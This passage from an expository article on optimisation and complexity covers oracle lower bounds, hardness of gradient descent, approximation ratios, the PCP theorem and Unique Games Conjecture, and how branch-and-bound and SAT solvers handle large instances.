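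Panos Pardalos and Stephen Vavasis showed that minimising a quadratic under linear constraints is NP-hard even if the quadratic curves downward in only one direction. Results like this support the mathematician R. Tyrrell Rockafellar's view that the real dividing line between easy and difficult problems is convexity. But Liberti points out that deciding whether a polynomial of degree four is convex is itself NP-hard, and that some NP-hard problems, including the clique problem, can be translated exactly into convex ones. The translation moves the difficulty into the constraints, so that even checking whether an option is permitted becomes NP-hard.

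### Searching without a formula

These results assume that P ≠ NP and that the optimiser has a formula for the function. Often there is no formula, and an engineer, for example, may only be able to simulate a design and read off its score. Theorists model this with an oracle, which returns the function's value at any point the method queries, and they count the queries. Arkadi Nemirovski and David Yudin developed this approach in a 1983 book.

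Suppose a function of n settings, each ranging from 0 to 1, has a known Lipschitz constant L, meaning that if no setting changes by more than h, the function changes by at most Lh. Nesterov (2012), in *Lecture 1*, proves that getting within ε of the minimum can require about (L/2ε)ⁿ evaluations.

The proof uses an adversary who answers the method's questions and makes up the function as he goes, as long as it stays consistent with the constant L. He divides each side of the cube into p equal parts, which makes pⁿ small cells, and answers 0 to every question. If the method asks fewer than pⁿ questions, counting its final answer as one, it misses at least one cell. The adversary then reveals a function that is 0 everywhere except in a missed cell, where it slopes down to a point at the centre. The centre is 1/(2p) from the faces of the cell, so the dip can be L/(2p) deep. All his answers fit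 this function, so the method's final answer is off by L/(2p).

For L = 2, n = 10 and ε = 0.01, L/(2ε) is 100 and the bound is 100¹⁰ = 10²⁰ evaluations. Each cell is 0.01 wide, and the dip is 2 × 0.005 = 0.01 deep. At a billion evaluations a second, the search would take about 3,000 years, and each extra setting would multiply the time by 100. Nesterov notes that no method has a better worst case than a plain grid with one evaluation at the centre of each cell. Random guessing doesn't help either, because if the adversary picks the cell at random, 10¹⁹ evaluations have only about a one in ten chance of finding the dip.

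This bound counts questions rather than computing steps, so it would hold even if P = NP or if the method had unlimited computing power between questions. But it covers only methods that treat the function as a black box. A program that can read the formula may find structure that rules out most of the cells.

An oracle that also reported slopes would not help, because the adversary's function is flat everywhere outside the hidden cell. The adversary can't do this with a convex function, because a convex function never falls below any of its tangents. Any point where the slope is zero is therefore a global minimum, and a nonzero slope rules out every point on its uphill side.

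Nesterov shows that a simple slope-following method needs about (LR/ε)² evaluations on a convex function, where R is the distance from the starting point to the minimum. If the search starts at the centre of the ten-dimensional cube, R is at most about 1.6, so with the same L and ε as before, 100,000 evaluations are enough, instead of 10²⁰. R can grow with n, but n does not appear in the formula itself. *ORF523* (2013), a set of Princeton lecture notes, calls this "astonishing" and gives it as the reason gradient methods suit very large problems.

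Convex functions have lower bounds too, which *Convex Optimization* (2014) credits to Nemirovski and Yudin. The growth rates in the table come from Nesterov's *Complexity and Simplicity of Optimization Problems* (2012). The table's last column gives the extra work needed to make the error ten times smaller.

| Function | Evaluations grow like | Work for a tenth of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Nonconvex, ten settings | 1/ε¹⁰ | 10 billion times as much |
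| Convex, possibly with sharp corners | 1/ε² | 100 times as much |
| Convex and smooth | 1/√ε | about 3 times as much |

The two convex rows apply to problems with a great many settings. When there are few, other methods can gain accuracy more cheaply.

### When nobody knows the Lipschitz constant

The adversary's dip is shallow only because the method knows L. If the function only has to be continuous, the adversary can make the dip arbitrarily deep, however small the cell. Lakshmanan (2024) concludes in *Uncomputability of Global Optima for Nonconvex Functions in the Oracle Model* that no algorithm can compute the global minimum from an oracle alone, even to within ε and with unlimited time.

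Computing the minimum here means eventually stopping with an answer guaranteed to be within ε of it. A search over finer and finer grids approaches the minimum of any continuous function, but the sampled values never show how close it has come. Any known limit on how fast the function varies makes the minimum computable, as Lakshmanan acknowledges, because that limit determines how fine the grid must be.

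*Every Call is Precious* (2025) describes a method for maximising a function that has a Lipschitz constant whose value is unknown. The method uses an estimate that eventually exceeds the true constant. With high probability, the method's error after N evaluations is then at most a fixed multiple of 1/N^(1/n), where n is the number of settings. With ten settings, halving that bound takes 1,024 times as many evaluations. The fixed multiple depends on the unknown constant, so the user still can't calculate when to stop.

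### Recognising a local optimum

If the global optimum is out of reach, a search might settle for a local one, but even checking whether a given point is a local optimum can be intractable. Katta Murty and Santosh Kabadi proved this in 1987 for the problem of checking whether setting every variable to zero gives a local minimum of a quadratic xᵀDx whose variables cannot be negative.

Halving every variable divides the value of such a quadratic by four but leaves its sign unchanged. If the function is negative at any permitted point, it is also negative at points as close to 0 as we like, which we reach by repeated halving. So to find out whether 0 is a local minimum, we have to know whether the function is negative at any permitted point, however distant.

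Motzkin and Straus's theorem supplies hard examples. Choose D so that

xᵀDx = (1 − 1/k) × (the sum of the variables)² − xᵀAx.

The theorem implies that this function is never negative if the largest clique has at most k points, and is negative somewhere if a larger clique exists. So 0 is a local minimum exactly when the network has no clique of more than k points. In the triangle with the extra point, if k = 2, a = b = c = t and d = 0, the function equals 4.5t² − 6t² = −1.5t². This is negative for every nonzero t, however small, so 0 is not a local minimum.

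A direction like this one is a short proof that the answer is "no", but no one knows how to give a short proof of every "yes". Liberti classifies the problem as coNP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem in coNP. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm solves it. Finding a local minimum is also NP-hard in general, even for polynomials of low degree.

It is usually easy to tell whether a given point is a local minimum. Without constraints, a point with nonzero slope is not one, and a point with zero slope is one if the function curves upward in every direction. The hard cases are points with zero slope where the function does not clearly curve upward in some directions. Murty tells students in his lecture slides that the best they can hope for in a nonconvex problem is a downhill sequence guaranteed to converge to a stationary point.

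### Finding a place where the slope is zero

A stationary or critical point is one where the slope is zero in every direction. It may be a local minimum, a local maximum or a saddle, which rises in some directions and falls in others. Critical points are easy to recognise, and gradient descent finds approximate ones quickly if the function never drops below some floor, its gradient changes at a limited rate, and the point only needs to be moderately flat.

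Let L now be the limit on how fast the gradient changes, and set the step size η to 1/L. Each step then lowers the function by at least the squared length of the gradient divided by 2L. While the gradient's length is above ε, each step therefore lowers the function by more than ε²/(2L). If the function starts H above its lower bound, there can be at most 2LH/ε² such steps. For L = 2, H = 1 and ε = 0.01, gradient descent needs at most 40,000 steps to reach a point where the gradient's length is at most 0.01, whatever the number of variables.

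Making ε ten times smaller multiplies this limit by 100. For ε = 10⁻³⁰, the limit is 4 × 10⁶⁰ steps, although 10⁻³⁰ takes only about thirty digits to write. The running time of a polynomial-time algorithm would have to grow with the number of digits, not with 1/ε.

Fearnley, Hollender and colleagues (2020) give strong evidence in *The Complexity of Gradient Descent* that no such algorithm exists. They study functions on a bounded region, such as a square, and look for a point where gradient descent would stop because the slope is nearly zero or the boundary blocks the way down. The input includes a circuit that computes the function, another that computes its gradient, and limits on how fast both can change. They show that even with two variables, the problem is complete for a class called PPAD ∩ PLS, meaning it is among the hardest problems in that class.

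Every problem in this class has a solution, and any proposed solution is easy to check. Such problems cannot be NP-hard unless NP = coNP, so Fearnley and colleagues needed another way to measure their difficulty. PLS covers searches by local improvement, such as exchanging links in a tour until no exchange shortens it. PPAD covers problems that amount to following a path through a huge network where each point has at most one arrow in and one arrow out. The solver is given the start of one path and has to find another endpoint. Following the improvements or arrows always leads to a solution, but it may take exponentially many steps.

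A fast algorithm for the gradient-descent problem would let us take any problem from PPAD and any problem from PLS and quickly solve at least one of the two. Most theorists doubt that this is possible, but its impossibility is an assumption that does not follow from P ≠ NP.

The result of Fearnley and colleagues applies only when the required precision is exponentially fine. At moderate precision, gradient descent solves their problem in polynomial time, and for convex functions other algorithms are fast even at the finest precision. Training neural networks, whose loss functions are nonconvex, seldom requires thirty digits of precision. Nautilus reports that gradient descent remains as effective as ever for most uses.

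The other two conditions, a floor on the objective and a limit on how fast its gradient changes, also matter. Cubic polynomials lack both. *On Approximate Computation of Critical Points* (Ahmadi and Hall, 2026) shows that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can take any cubic polynomial in n variables that has a critical point and always return a point where the gradient's length is at most 2ⁿ.

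Their proof writes "x marks out a clique of the required size" as a list of equations q₁(x) = 0, q₂(x) = 0 and so on, and builds the polynomial

C × (y₁q₁(x) + y₂q₂(x) + …).

The slope in the direction of y₁ is C × q₁(x), and the slopes in the other y directions have the same form. These slopes can all be zero only if x satisfies every equation. When it does, setting every y to zero makes the remaining slopes zero too, so a critical point exists exactly when the clique does. If there is no clique, the equations fail by a noticeable margin at every x, and a large enough C makes the gradient longer than 2ⁿ.

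How generous a tolerance of 2ⁿ is depends on the size of the coefficients, because multiplying a polynomial by a constant multiplies its slopes by the same constant. A variant of the theorem shows that the problem is still NP-hard when the coefficients grow only polynomially with n and the tolerance is any fixed power of n.

When a function is bounded below, there are always points where its slope is almost zero. Ahmadi and Hall prove that finding one is still hard for some polynomials of degree four, but their proof applies only when the point must lie within a distance of 2ⁿ from the origin. They leave open whether the problem becomes easy without this limit.

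They also show that a function can be hard to minimise even if every critical point is a global minimum. One example is the sum of the squared errors in a set of quadratic equations in variables x, multiplied by eʷ, where w is an extra variable and the equations have a solution that nobody can find quickly. The only critical points are exact solutions of the equations, so finding one is as hard as solving them. It is easy to reach a point where the function is almost flat, though, because lowering w makes every slope as small as we like without bringing x any closer to a solution.

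## How close to the best can a fast algorithm guarantee to get?

When nobody can find the best option in reasonable time, a fast algorithm may still guarantee one that is nearly as good. An algorithm's approximation ratio is a proven bound on the factor by which its answer can fall short of the optimum on any instance. If an algorithm for a minimisation problem has a ratio of 2, the value of its answer is never more than twice the minimum. For a maximisation problem, a ratio of 0.9 means the value is always at least 90% of the maximum. Always driving to the nearest unvisited town has no constant ratio, because for any factor, there is a map on which the resulting tour exceeds the shortest one by more than that factor.

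To prove a ratio, we have to compare the algorithm's answer with an optimum that nobody knows. We usually do this indirectly, by comparing the answer with a bound that is easy to find, like the 14 km lower bound for the four places on the straight road.

### Vertex cover and knapsack

Suppose a city wants a camera at one or both ends of every street, using as few cameras as possible. This is the vertex cover problem. No street joins two junctions without cameras, so those junctions form an independent set, and the smallest cover leaves the largest independent set. Finding that set is NP-hard, so finding the smallest cover is too.

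A simple rule never uses more than twice the minimum number of cameras. It picks any street with no camera at either end, puts cameras at both ends, and repeats until every street has a camera at one or both ends. If the rule picks k streets, it places 2k cameras. No two of these streets share a junction, because neither end of a street has a camera when the rule picks it. Any valid plan therefore needs a separate camera for each of them, so the minimum is at least k.

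Putting a camera at only one end of each street can use far more cameras than the original rule, even though it sounds as if it would use fewer. If 50 dead-end streets meet at one junction, a single camera there is enough. The one-end rule might put cameras at all 50 outer ends, while the original rule uses two cameras.

For the knapsack problem, we can get as close to the optimum as we like. A van can carry a limited weight, and we want to load the most valuable set of parcels. Let W(i, v) be the least weight of any selection from the first i parcels that is worth exactly v. Either the selection leaves out parcel i or it includes it, so

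W(i, v) = the smaller of W(i − 1, v) and W(i − 1, v − value of i) + weight of i.

The value of the best load is the largest v for which W(n, v) is within the limit. This is dynamic programming again, and the table needs an entry for each combination of parcel and possible total value. With 100 parcels worth up to 10¹⁸ pence each, the table could have 10²² entries.

Rounding the values shrinks the table. Let V be the value of the most valuable parcel, and suppose every parcel fits in the van by itself. To lose at most a fraction ε of the optimum, we divide every value by K = εV/n, round down, and solve the rounded problem exactly. Rounding loses less than K of each parcel's value, so it loses less than nK = εV over a whole load. The best load is worth at least V, so the loss is less than a fraction ε of the optimum.

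The rounded values are at most n/ε, and the table has about n³/ε entries. For 100 parcels and a tolerance of 1%, that is 10⁸ entries, which take a tenth of a second to fill at a billion steps a second. A tolerance of 0.1% takes one second. This method doesn't find the exact optimum in polynomial time, because the tolerance would have to be smaller than one penny divided by the value of the best load. When values have 20 digits, 1/ε would then be at least 10¹⁹.

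A method that works for any chosen tolerance is called an approximation scheme. Some are much slower than this one. If the running time grows like n^(1/ε), for example, a tolerance of ε = 1% takes about n¹⁰⁰ steps.

### Tours and cuts

The salesman's problem has a ratio of about 1.5 if the distances are metric, meaning that going straight from one city to another is never longer than going through a third. *Limits of Approximation Algorithms* (2010), a set of lecture notes, first obtains a ratio of 2 from the shortest spanning tree, which the cable company's greedy rule finds quickly. Deleting one link from the shortest tour leaves a spanning tree, so the shortest tree is no longer than the shortest tour. If the salesman travels along each link of the tree once in each direction, he visits every city and travels at most twice the length of the shortest tour. He can then skip cities he has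 already visited without making the trip longer, because the distances are metric.

Nicos Christofides in 1976, and Anatoly Serdyukov independently two years later, found a way to turn the tree into a round trip while adding less distance. A driver can use every link exactly once and return to the start if the links connect all the cities and each city has an even number of them. Doubling every link in the tree makes these numbers even, but only the cities with an odd number of links need an extra one. The number of such cities is always even, so they can be joined in pairs, and a fast algorithm can find the pairing with the shortest total distance.

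The shortest pairing of the odd cities is at most half as long as the shortest tour. If we follow the shortest tour but visit only the odd cities, we get a loop that is no longer than the tour. Taking every second link of this loop gives one way to pair the cities, and the remaining links give another. The shorter of the two is at most half the length of the loop. The tree and the pairing together are therefore at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest tour.

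Nobody improved on this for general metric distances for more than forty years. Then Anna Karlin, Nathan Klein and Shayan Oveis Gharan presented a randomised algorithm in *A (Slightly) Improved Approximation Algorithm for Metric TSP* (2020), with a proven improvement of only about 10⁻³⁶. The algorithm may be much better than its proven ratio, because they knew of no instance on which its tours average more than 4/3 of the optimal length. They also report that guaranteeing a ratio below 123/122, or within about 0.8% of the optimum, is NP-hard. For cities on a flat map with straight-line distances, there is an approximation scheme.

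In the maximum cut problem, we divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. If we assign each point to a group by tossing a coin, each link has an even chance of running between the groups, so on average we cut half of all the links, which is at least half the maximum. In 1995 Michel Goemans and David Williamson raised this guarantee to about 0.878 of the maximum by first solving a related convex problem.

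Each point i gets a number xᵢ, which is 1 if the point is in the first group and −1 if it is in the second. A link between i and j adds (1 − xᵢxⱼ)/2 to the score. This amount is 1 if the link crosses between the groups and 0 if it doesn't. Goemans and Williamson replaced each number with an arrow of length 1 in a space of many dimensions, and each product xᵢxⱼ with the cosine of the angle between the arrows for i and j. This relaxed problem includes all the original options, so its maximum is at least as large as the largest cut. It is also convex, so a polynomial-time algorithm can solve it to any reasonable precision.

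The algorithm then forms two groups by slicing the space in half at random through the origin and grouping the points by the side their arrows lie on. Two arrows at an angle θ, in radians, land on opposite sides with probability θ/π, and their link contributes (1 − cos θ)/2 to the relaxed score. The probability is always at least 0.878 times the contribution, with the lowest ratio at about 134 degrees. The average cut is therefore at least 0.878 times the relaxed maximum, and so at least 0.878 times the largest cut.

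In a triangle, for example, the best arrows are 120 degrees apart and score 3 × 0.75 = 2.25. Each pair lands on opposite sides with probability 2/3, so on average two links cross, which is the most any division of a triangle can achieve.

### When no constant ratio is possible

If the distances can be arbitrary, no fast algorithm for the travelling salesman problem can guarantee a tour within a constant factor of the shortest unless P = NP. Suppose a fast algorithm always found a tour at most 1,000 times as long as the shortest, and we want to know whether some loop along the links of a given 100-point network visits every point once. This is one of Karp's NP-hard problems. We can set the distance between two points to 1 if they share a link and to 100,001 if they don't.

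If the loop exists, the shortest tour has length 100, so the algorithm has to return a tour no longer than 100,000. If the loop doesn't exist, every tour includes at least one unlinked pair and is longer than 100,000. The length of the algorithm's tour therefore shows whether the loop exists. The same argument works for n points and a ratio of r if unlinked pairs are a distance of rn + 1 apart. Even a ratio of 2ⁿ is impossible to guarantee, because that distance still takes only about n binary digits to write down. The argument doesn't apply to Christofides's method, whose guarantee requires metric distances, because the distances used here are not metric.

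In the travelling salesman reduction, a single missing link makes a tour enormously longer. In most problems one mistake changes the objective very little, so the reductions used to prove NP-hardness do not rule out good approximations. For example, a formula with a million clauses can be unsatisfiable even though some assignment makes all but one of them true. A guarantee of reaching 99% of the maximum is not enough to distinguish that formula from a satisfiable one.

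### The PCP theorem

In 1992, Sanjeev Arora and several colleagues proved the PCP theorem, which gives a polynomial-time translation from any problem in NP to 3-SAT that creates a gap between yes and no answers. If the original answer is yes, some setting of the variables satisfies every clause, and if it is no, every setting leaves at least a fraction δ of the clauses false. Here δ is a fixed number greater than zero that doesn't depend on the formula's length. A fast algorithm that guaranteed more than a fraction 1 − δ of the maximum could tell these cases apart, and so could solve every problem in NP quickly.

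PCP stands for "probabilistically checkable proof". We can treat a setting of the variables as a proof that the answer is yes, and check it by picking clauses at random and reading the three variables in each. If δ were 1%, checking 500 clauses would expose a false proof with over 99% probability. The checker would read at most 1,500 values, even if the proof contained a trillion.

Reductions can carry this gap to other problems. In the network of triangles from the reduction to independent set, the size of the largest independent set equals the largest number of clauses that any setting satisfies. If we then remove every link and join every pair of points that had no link, the independent sets become cliques of the same size.

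We can also widen the gap for cliques by building a new network with a point for every ordered pair of old points. We link (a, b) to (c, d) if a and c are linked or the same, and b and d are too. If the old network's largest clique had ω points, the new one's has ω². With lists of 69 old points instead of pairs, a gap of 1% becomes a factor of two. A network of n points then becomes one of n⁶⁹ points, which is enormous but still a fixed power of n. Using longer lists, we can show that no fast algorithm can guarantee any other constant ratio either, unless P = NP.

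Johan Håstad and David Zuckerman proved a much stronger result, that for any ε greater than zero, it is NP-hard to guarantee a clique within a factor of n^(1−ε) of the largest in a graph of n points. A single point is a clique within a factor of n, so in the worst case a fast algorithm can do little better than return one point.

Håstad also found that the exact limit is 7/8 for 3-SAT formulas in which each clause has three different variables. If each variable is set by a coin toss, all three literals in a clause are false with probability 1/8, so on average 7/8 of the clauses are true. A program can reach this level without randomness by setting one variable at a time, always choosing the value that leaves the higher expected number of true clauses.

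Håstad proved that, for every ε greater than zero, it is NP-hard to guarantee satisfying a fraction 7/8 + ε of the clauses, even when some setting satisfies all of them. So unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can beat random guessing by any fixed margin on every such formula.

He proved a similar result for linear equations with three unknowns each. Researchers have applied it to maximum cut by replacing each equation with a small network, called a gadget, whose best cut is larger when the equation holds. This shows that guaranteeing a cut of more than 16/17 (about 0.941) of the maximum is NP-hard.

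Ni (2026), in *Improved NP-Hardness of Approximation for Max-3-Cut…*, does the same for division into three groups. One of Ni's gadgets is a triangle whose corners stand for the three unknowns, plus a fourth point joined to each corner by a link of weight 3. If exactly two corners are in the same group, the best placement of the fourth point cuts 11 of the total weight of 12. Otherwise it cuts 9. Ni combines such gadgets to lower the limit from 16/17 to 27/29, or about 0.931. The best algorithm guarantees about 0.836.

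### The Unique Games Conjecture

The table compares the guarantees that fast algorithms can achieve with those that are NP-hard to achieve. The figures are multiples of the minimum for minimisation problems and fractions of the maximum for maximisation problems.

| Problem | A fast algorithm guarantees | NP-hard to guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Knapsack | Any fixed fraction below 1 | The exact maximum |
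| Exact 3-SAT, counting true clauses | 7/8 | Any fixed fraction above 7/8 |
| Maximum cut | 0.878 | Any fixed fraction above 0.941 |
| Metric travelling salesman | Just under 1.5 | Below 1.008 |
| Vertex cover | 2 | Any fixed ratio below 1.414 |
| Maximum clique | Little better than 1/n | 1/n^(1−ε) |
| Travelling salesman, any distances | No constant | Any constant |

For maximum cut, vertex cover and the metric travelling salesman problem, there is still a wide range of approximation ratios with neither an accepted fast algorithm nor an accepted proof of NP-hardness. Subhash Khot proposed the Unique Games Conjecture in 2002 as a way to make progress on such problems.

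In a unique game, we give each point of a network one of a fixed number of colours. Each link has a rule that pairs off the colours one to one, so the colour at one end determines the colour at the other. If some colouring satisfies every rule, we can find it quickly by trying each colour at one point and working out the colours it forces elsewhere, as with 2-SAT. Khot conjectured that the problem becomes very hard once a few rules have to fail. More precisely, he conjectured that for every ε greater than zero, there is a number of colours for which it is NP-hard to tell games where some colouring satisfies at least 1 − ε of the rules from games where none satisfies more than ε. For ε = 1%, that means telling games where at least 99% of the rules can be satisfied together from games where at most 1% can.

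If the conjecture is true, guaranteeing more than Goemans and Williamson's 0.878 is NP-hard. According to *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), relaxations of the kind they used would then give the best possible ratios for a large class of problems. The conjecture would also mean that no fast algorithm for vertex cover could beat the simple camera rule by a fixed factor. These are worst-case limits, so fast algorithms can sometimes do better than 0.878, for instance if every point has at most a fixed number of links, as *Optimal Algorithms and Hardness for Max-Cut in Bounded Degree Graphs* (2026) discusses.

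Researchers had already proved part of the conjecture, with one half in place of 1 − ε. Fei, Minzer and Wang (2026), in *On the Hardness of 4-to-1 Games with Perfect Completeness*, call this the best evidence for it so far. They prove a related conjecture of Khot's about games in which the colour at one end can leave four choices at the other. Their result implies that even if a network can be coloured with three colours so that no link joins two points of the same colour, it is NP-hard to find such a colouring with any fixed number of colours, even a million. Researchers had previously proved this only for up to five colours.

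The three published early because Dor Minzer had heard in September that OpenAI might have a proof of the full conjecture, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026). On 6 October OpenAI released a proof among 722 manuscripts written by an AI model. The next day, Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that the proof came with a Lean certificate but that apparently no human had yet understood it. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz told him that the release also contained direct proofs of NP-hardness for maximum cut and related problems. If those proofs are right, the 0.878 limit for maximum cut does not depend on the conjecture.

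The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts and corrected fourteen because of sign errors, according to Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026). Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, surveyed the release as it stood on 11 October and found the Unique Games proof still there with its Lean version. But OpenAI's catalogue marked the review of its formal proofs as "unchecked", and Xie did not run the Lean code. Ni still treated the statement as a conjecture in November.

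Confirming the Lean proof should take much less work than understanding the manuscript, because reviewers only have to run the code and check that its formal statement matches Khot's. The conjecture and the limits of 0.878 and 2 that depend on it are probably true, but they remain unconfirmed until independent experts report that they have made these checks.

### The same optimum with different ratios

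How close a fast algorithm can guarantee to get depends on what the objective counts, even when the best plan stays the same. Suppose a city with 1,000 junctions needs at least 500 cameras, so the best plan leaves 500 junctions free. The camera rule guarantees at most twice the minimum number of cameras, so it might put one at every junction and leave none free. Minimising cameras and maximising free junctions lead to the same best plan, but guaranteeing any constant fraction of the maximum number of free junctions is NP-hard.

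Motzkin and Straus's quadratic shows the same effect for cliques. Its maximum is 1 − 1/ω, where ω is the number of points in the largest clique. Splitting the weight equally between any two linked points scores 1/2, and the maximum is always below 1, so getting at least half of it is trivial. But this gives a clique of only two points, even when the largest has 1,000 and the maximum is 0.999.

Whether a fast algorithm can guarantee a good enough answer therefore depends on the objective. We can load a van to within 1% of the best value in a fraction of a second. But unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee to find a group of mutual friends even 1% as large as the largest one in every network.

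## Why are large instances of NP-hard problems solved in practice?

The limits described so far concern the hardest instance of each size. A haulier planning tomorrow's deliveries needs to solve only one instance, which may be much easier. In March 2025 William Cook and three colleagues finished proving that they had found the shortest walking tour of 81,998 bars in South Korea. There are about 2 × 10³⁶⁷³⁰⁸ possible tours, according to the University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea*. The proof used branch and bound, which is also the core of most commercial software for integer programming.

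### Branch and bound

Branch and bound splits the options into groups and discards a group once a bound shows that nothing in the group is better than the best option found so far. Suppose a van can carry 10 kg, and we have four parcels.

| Parcel | Weight | Value | Value per kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 kg | £60 | £10 |
| B | 5 kg | £45 | £9 |
| C | 4 kg | £32 | £8 |
| D | 3 kg | £15 | £5 |

If we load the parcels in order of value per kilogram and skip any that don't fit, the van carries A and C, worth £92. To see whether another load could beat this, we pretend we can cut parcels up. The best load is then all of A and four-fifths of B, worth £96. Loads of whole parcels are still allowed, so none of them can be worth more than £96. The difference between the best solution found and the proven bound, here £4, is called the optimality gap.

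We now split the loads into those without B and those with it. Without B, the best load is A and C even if we can cut parcels, so nothing in this group beats £92. With B, 5 kg is left, and adding five-sixths of A gives a bound of £95. This exceeds £92, so we split the group again, by whether the load includes A. A and B together weigh 11 kg, which is too heavy. With B but not A, the bound is £82, from B, C and a third of D, so we can discard all four of these loads at once. A and C are therefore the best of the 16 possible selections.

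A tighter bound shortens the search. The van can't carry both A and B, so we can require the fractions of A and B to add up to at most 1. Every load of whole parcels that fits in the van obeys this rule, but it excludes all of A with four-fifths of B. Under the new rule, replacing A with B loses £15 per parcel and frees only 1 kg, which is worth £5 when filled with D. The best load is therefore A and C even if parcels can be divided, which we have proved without splitting the problem into cases. A rule like this is called a cutting plane.

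Ralph Gomory found a general method for generating cutting planes in the 1950s. Researchers thought his cuts were only of theoretical interest until the cuts performed well in experiments in the 1990s (*Operational Research*, 2023). One commercial solver became almost ten times as fast when it first included cutting planes and some supporting features, according to *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023).

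### How much have solvers improved?

*Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) measures the gains from software and hardware separately. For integer programs that both old and new solvers could solve within a day, the new solvers were about 50 times as fast on the same modern computer. Running old programs on a Pentium III and on the modern computer showed that hardware had become about 20 times as fast. Together, the software and hardware gains give a speedup of about 1,000 times.

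That average leaves out the largest change. Of 240 instances in a standard benchmark, 149 could not be solved by any old solver within a full day on the modern computer. The new solvers' typical time on them was 104 seconds. No meaningful speed-up can include these instances, because nobody knows how long the old solvers would have needed. Koch and colleagues show that the "speed-up" could be anywhere from 37 to more than 8,000, depending on the time limit and the penalty for missing it.

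Other estimates are much larger. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) cites a 780,000-fold improvement in software alone between 1991 and 2015. That period is longer and includes the arrival of cutting planes, but the treatment of unsolved instances may also explain some of the difference. Even the factor of 50 may be too high, because companies tune their solvers on the public benchmarks.

A faster computer would have helped the old solvers very little, because only 14 instances took them between two and 24 hours. They either solved the rest in under two hours or failed to solve them within 24. Better software helps more because it examines fewer subproblems. On one instance, an old solver needed 28,354 subproblems and 32 hours on the Pentium III, while a new solver on the modern machine finished in under three seconds without splitting the problem. But five instances from a 2003 collection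 still had no proven optimum when Koch and colleagues wrote their paper.

### How SAT solvers learn from contradictions

A SAT solver also searches a tree of choices, but it has no objective to bound. Most modern ones use conflict-driven clause learning, which turns each dead end into a new clause. Krüger, Lorenz and Wörz (2022), in *Too much information*, illustrate the method with this list of clauses:

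(not-x₁ or x₂), (not-x₂ or x₃ or x₄), (not-x₂ or not-x₅), (not-x₄ or x₅ or x₆), (not-x₇ or x₈), (not-x₈ or not-x₉), (x₉ or not-x₁₀), (x₃ or not-x₈ or x₁₀)

The solver chooses a value for one variable and works out the consequences. Whenever all but one of a clause's literals are false, the last one has to be true. When no more values can be deduced this way, the solver makes another choice.

| Choice | What follows |
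|---|---|
| x₁ true | x₂ true, x₅ false |
| x₃ false | x₄ true, x₆ true |
| x₇ true | x₈ true, x₉ false, x₁₀ both true and false |

Simple backtracking would now reverse the last choice, and might later run into the same contradiction with a different value of x₁. A solver with clause learning instead traces the contradiction to its cause. The last clause makes x₁₀ true because x₃ is false and x₈ is true. The clause before it makes x₁₀ false because x₉ is false, which follows from x₈ being true. So x₃ cannot be false while x₈ is true, whatever the other variables are. The solver records this as a new clause, (x₃ or not-x₈), which rules out a quarter of all settings of the ten variables.

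It then jumps back to the point where it had just made x₃ false. The new clause makes x₈ false, which makes x₇ false too. Setting x₉ and x₁₀ to false completes a solution.

A solver can learn millions of clauses, and checking them all slows it down, so it regularly deletes those that seem least useful. Deleting clauses may also reduce the number of contradictions the solver reaches before it finishes. Krüger and colleagues recorded every clause that a leading solver learned on an instance, added random selections of them to the original formula and ran the solver again. On a surprising number of instances it did much worse, whether they measured time or the number of contradictions. They write that researchers still have only a limited understanding of what makes these solvers fast.

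We know roughly how much the software has contributed. In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) ran three old and three new solvers on a computer from 1999 and another from 2019. The table shows how many of 200 instances each group solved, with a limit of 15 minutes per instance.

| Computer | Solvers from 1996–2003 | Solvers from 2016–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 37 to 73 | 77 to 106 |
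| 2019 | 71 to 93 | 188 to 195 |

New software on the old machine did slightly better than old software on the new machine. The result depends on the choice of instances, which had to be small enough for the old computer.

### Record tours

For the Korean tour, Cook's team used a linear program that gives every link a value between 0 and 1. In a real tour, used links have the value 1 and the rest have 0. The values of the links at each stop must add up to two, because a tour arrives once and leaves once. Several separate loops would also meet this condition, so another rule requires the values of the links leaving any group of stops to add up to at least two. There are far too many groups to list, so the team's program, Concorde, adds only the rules that its current solution breaks. It then looks for other kinds of cutting plane, and finally branches.

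Keld Helsgaun's heuristic program, LKH, found a tour within 0.09% of the optimum about an hour after he received the data. He had the optimal tour the next day, but nobody could yet prove it was optimal. The proof took three months and about 44 years of processor time, according to the University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation*. The team spent longer on cutting planes than before and tried 16 ways of splitting each subproblem before choosing one. The proof needed only 2,121 subproblems, compared with 386,025 for a 2021 tour of 57,912 Dutch monuments. The team can't tell whether the new strategy was better or just lucky on this instance.

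The Korean tour is the largest solved instance based on a road map. A slightly larger solved instance has 85,900 points from a chip-design problem and uses straight-line distances. Applegate, Bixby and colleagues (2009) report in *Certification of an optimal TSP tour through 85,900 cities* that solving it took 136 years of processor time. They published a 32-megabyte certificate of the tour's optimality, which a separate program can check in 569 hours. Optimal tours are not known to always have short proofs of optimality, but this proof is about 2,000 times faster to check than it was to find.

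No tour of 1,904,711 places around the world has been proved optimal. In October 2025 Yuichi Nagata shortened the best known tour by 44 metres, to about 7.5 million kilometres. According to the University of Waterloo's *World TSP*, the best lower bound, from 2007, shows that this tour is at most 0.0471% longer than the optimum, or about 3,500 km. Nobody knows how much of that gap is due to the tour being too long and how much to the bound being too low.

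Size is only a rough guide to difficulty. The University of Waterloo's *Status of National TSP Instances* still lists a gap of 0.031% for a 33,708-city instance in Burma, although it is less than half the size of the Korean instance. The university's *More Tours of South Korea* reports that a tour of 383 Korean mountains took 0.88 seconds to solve on a desktop computer.

### Why the last fraction of a per cent costs so much

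In the 85,900-point instance, a tour from 1991 was already within 0.1% of the optimum. The first branch-and-bound run, in 2004, reduced the gap to 0.0209% in less than nine months of processor time. According to the University of Waterloo's log, closing the remaining gap took another 126 years of processor time.

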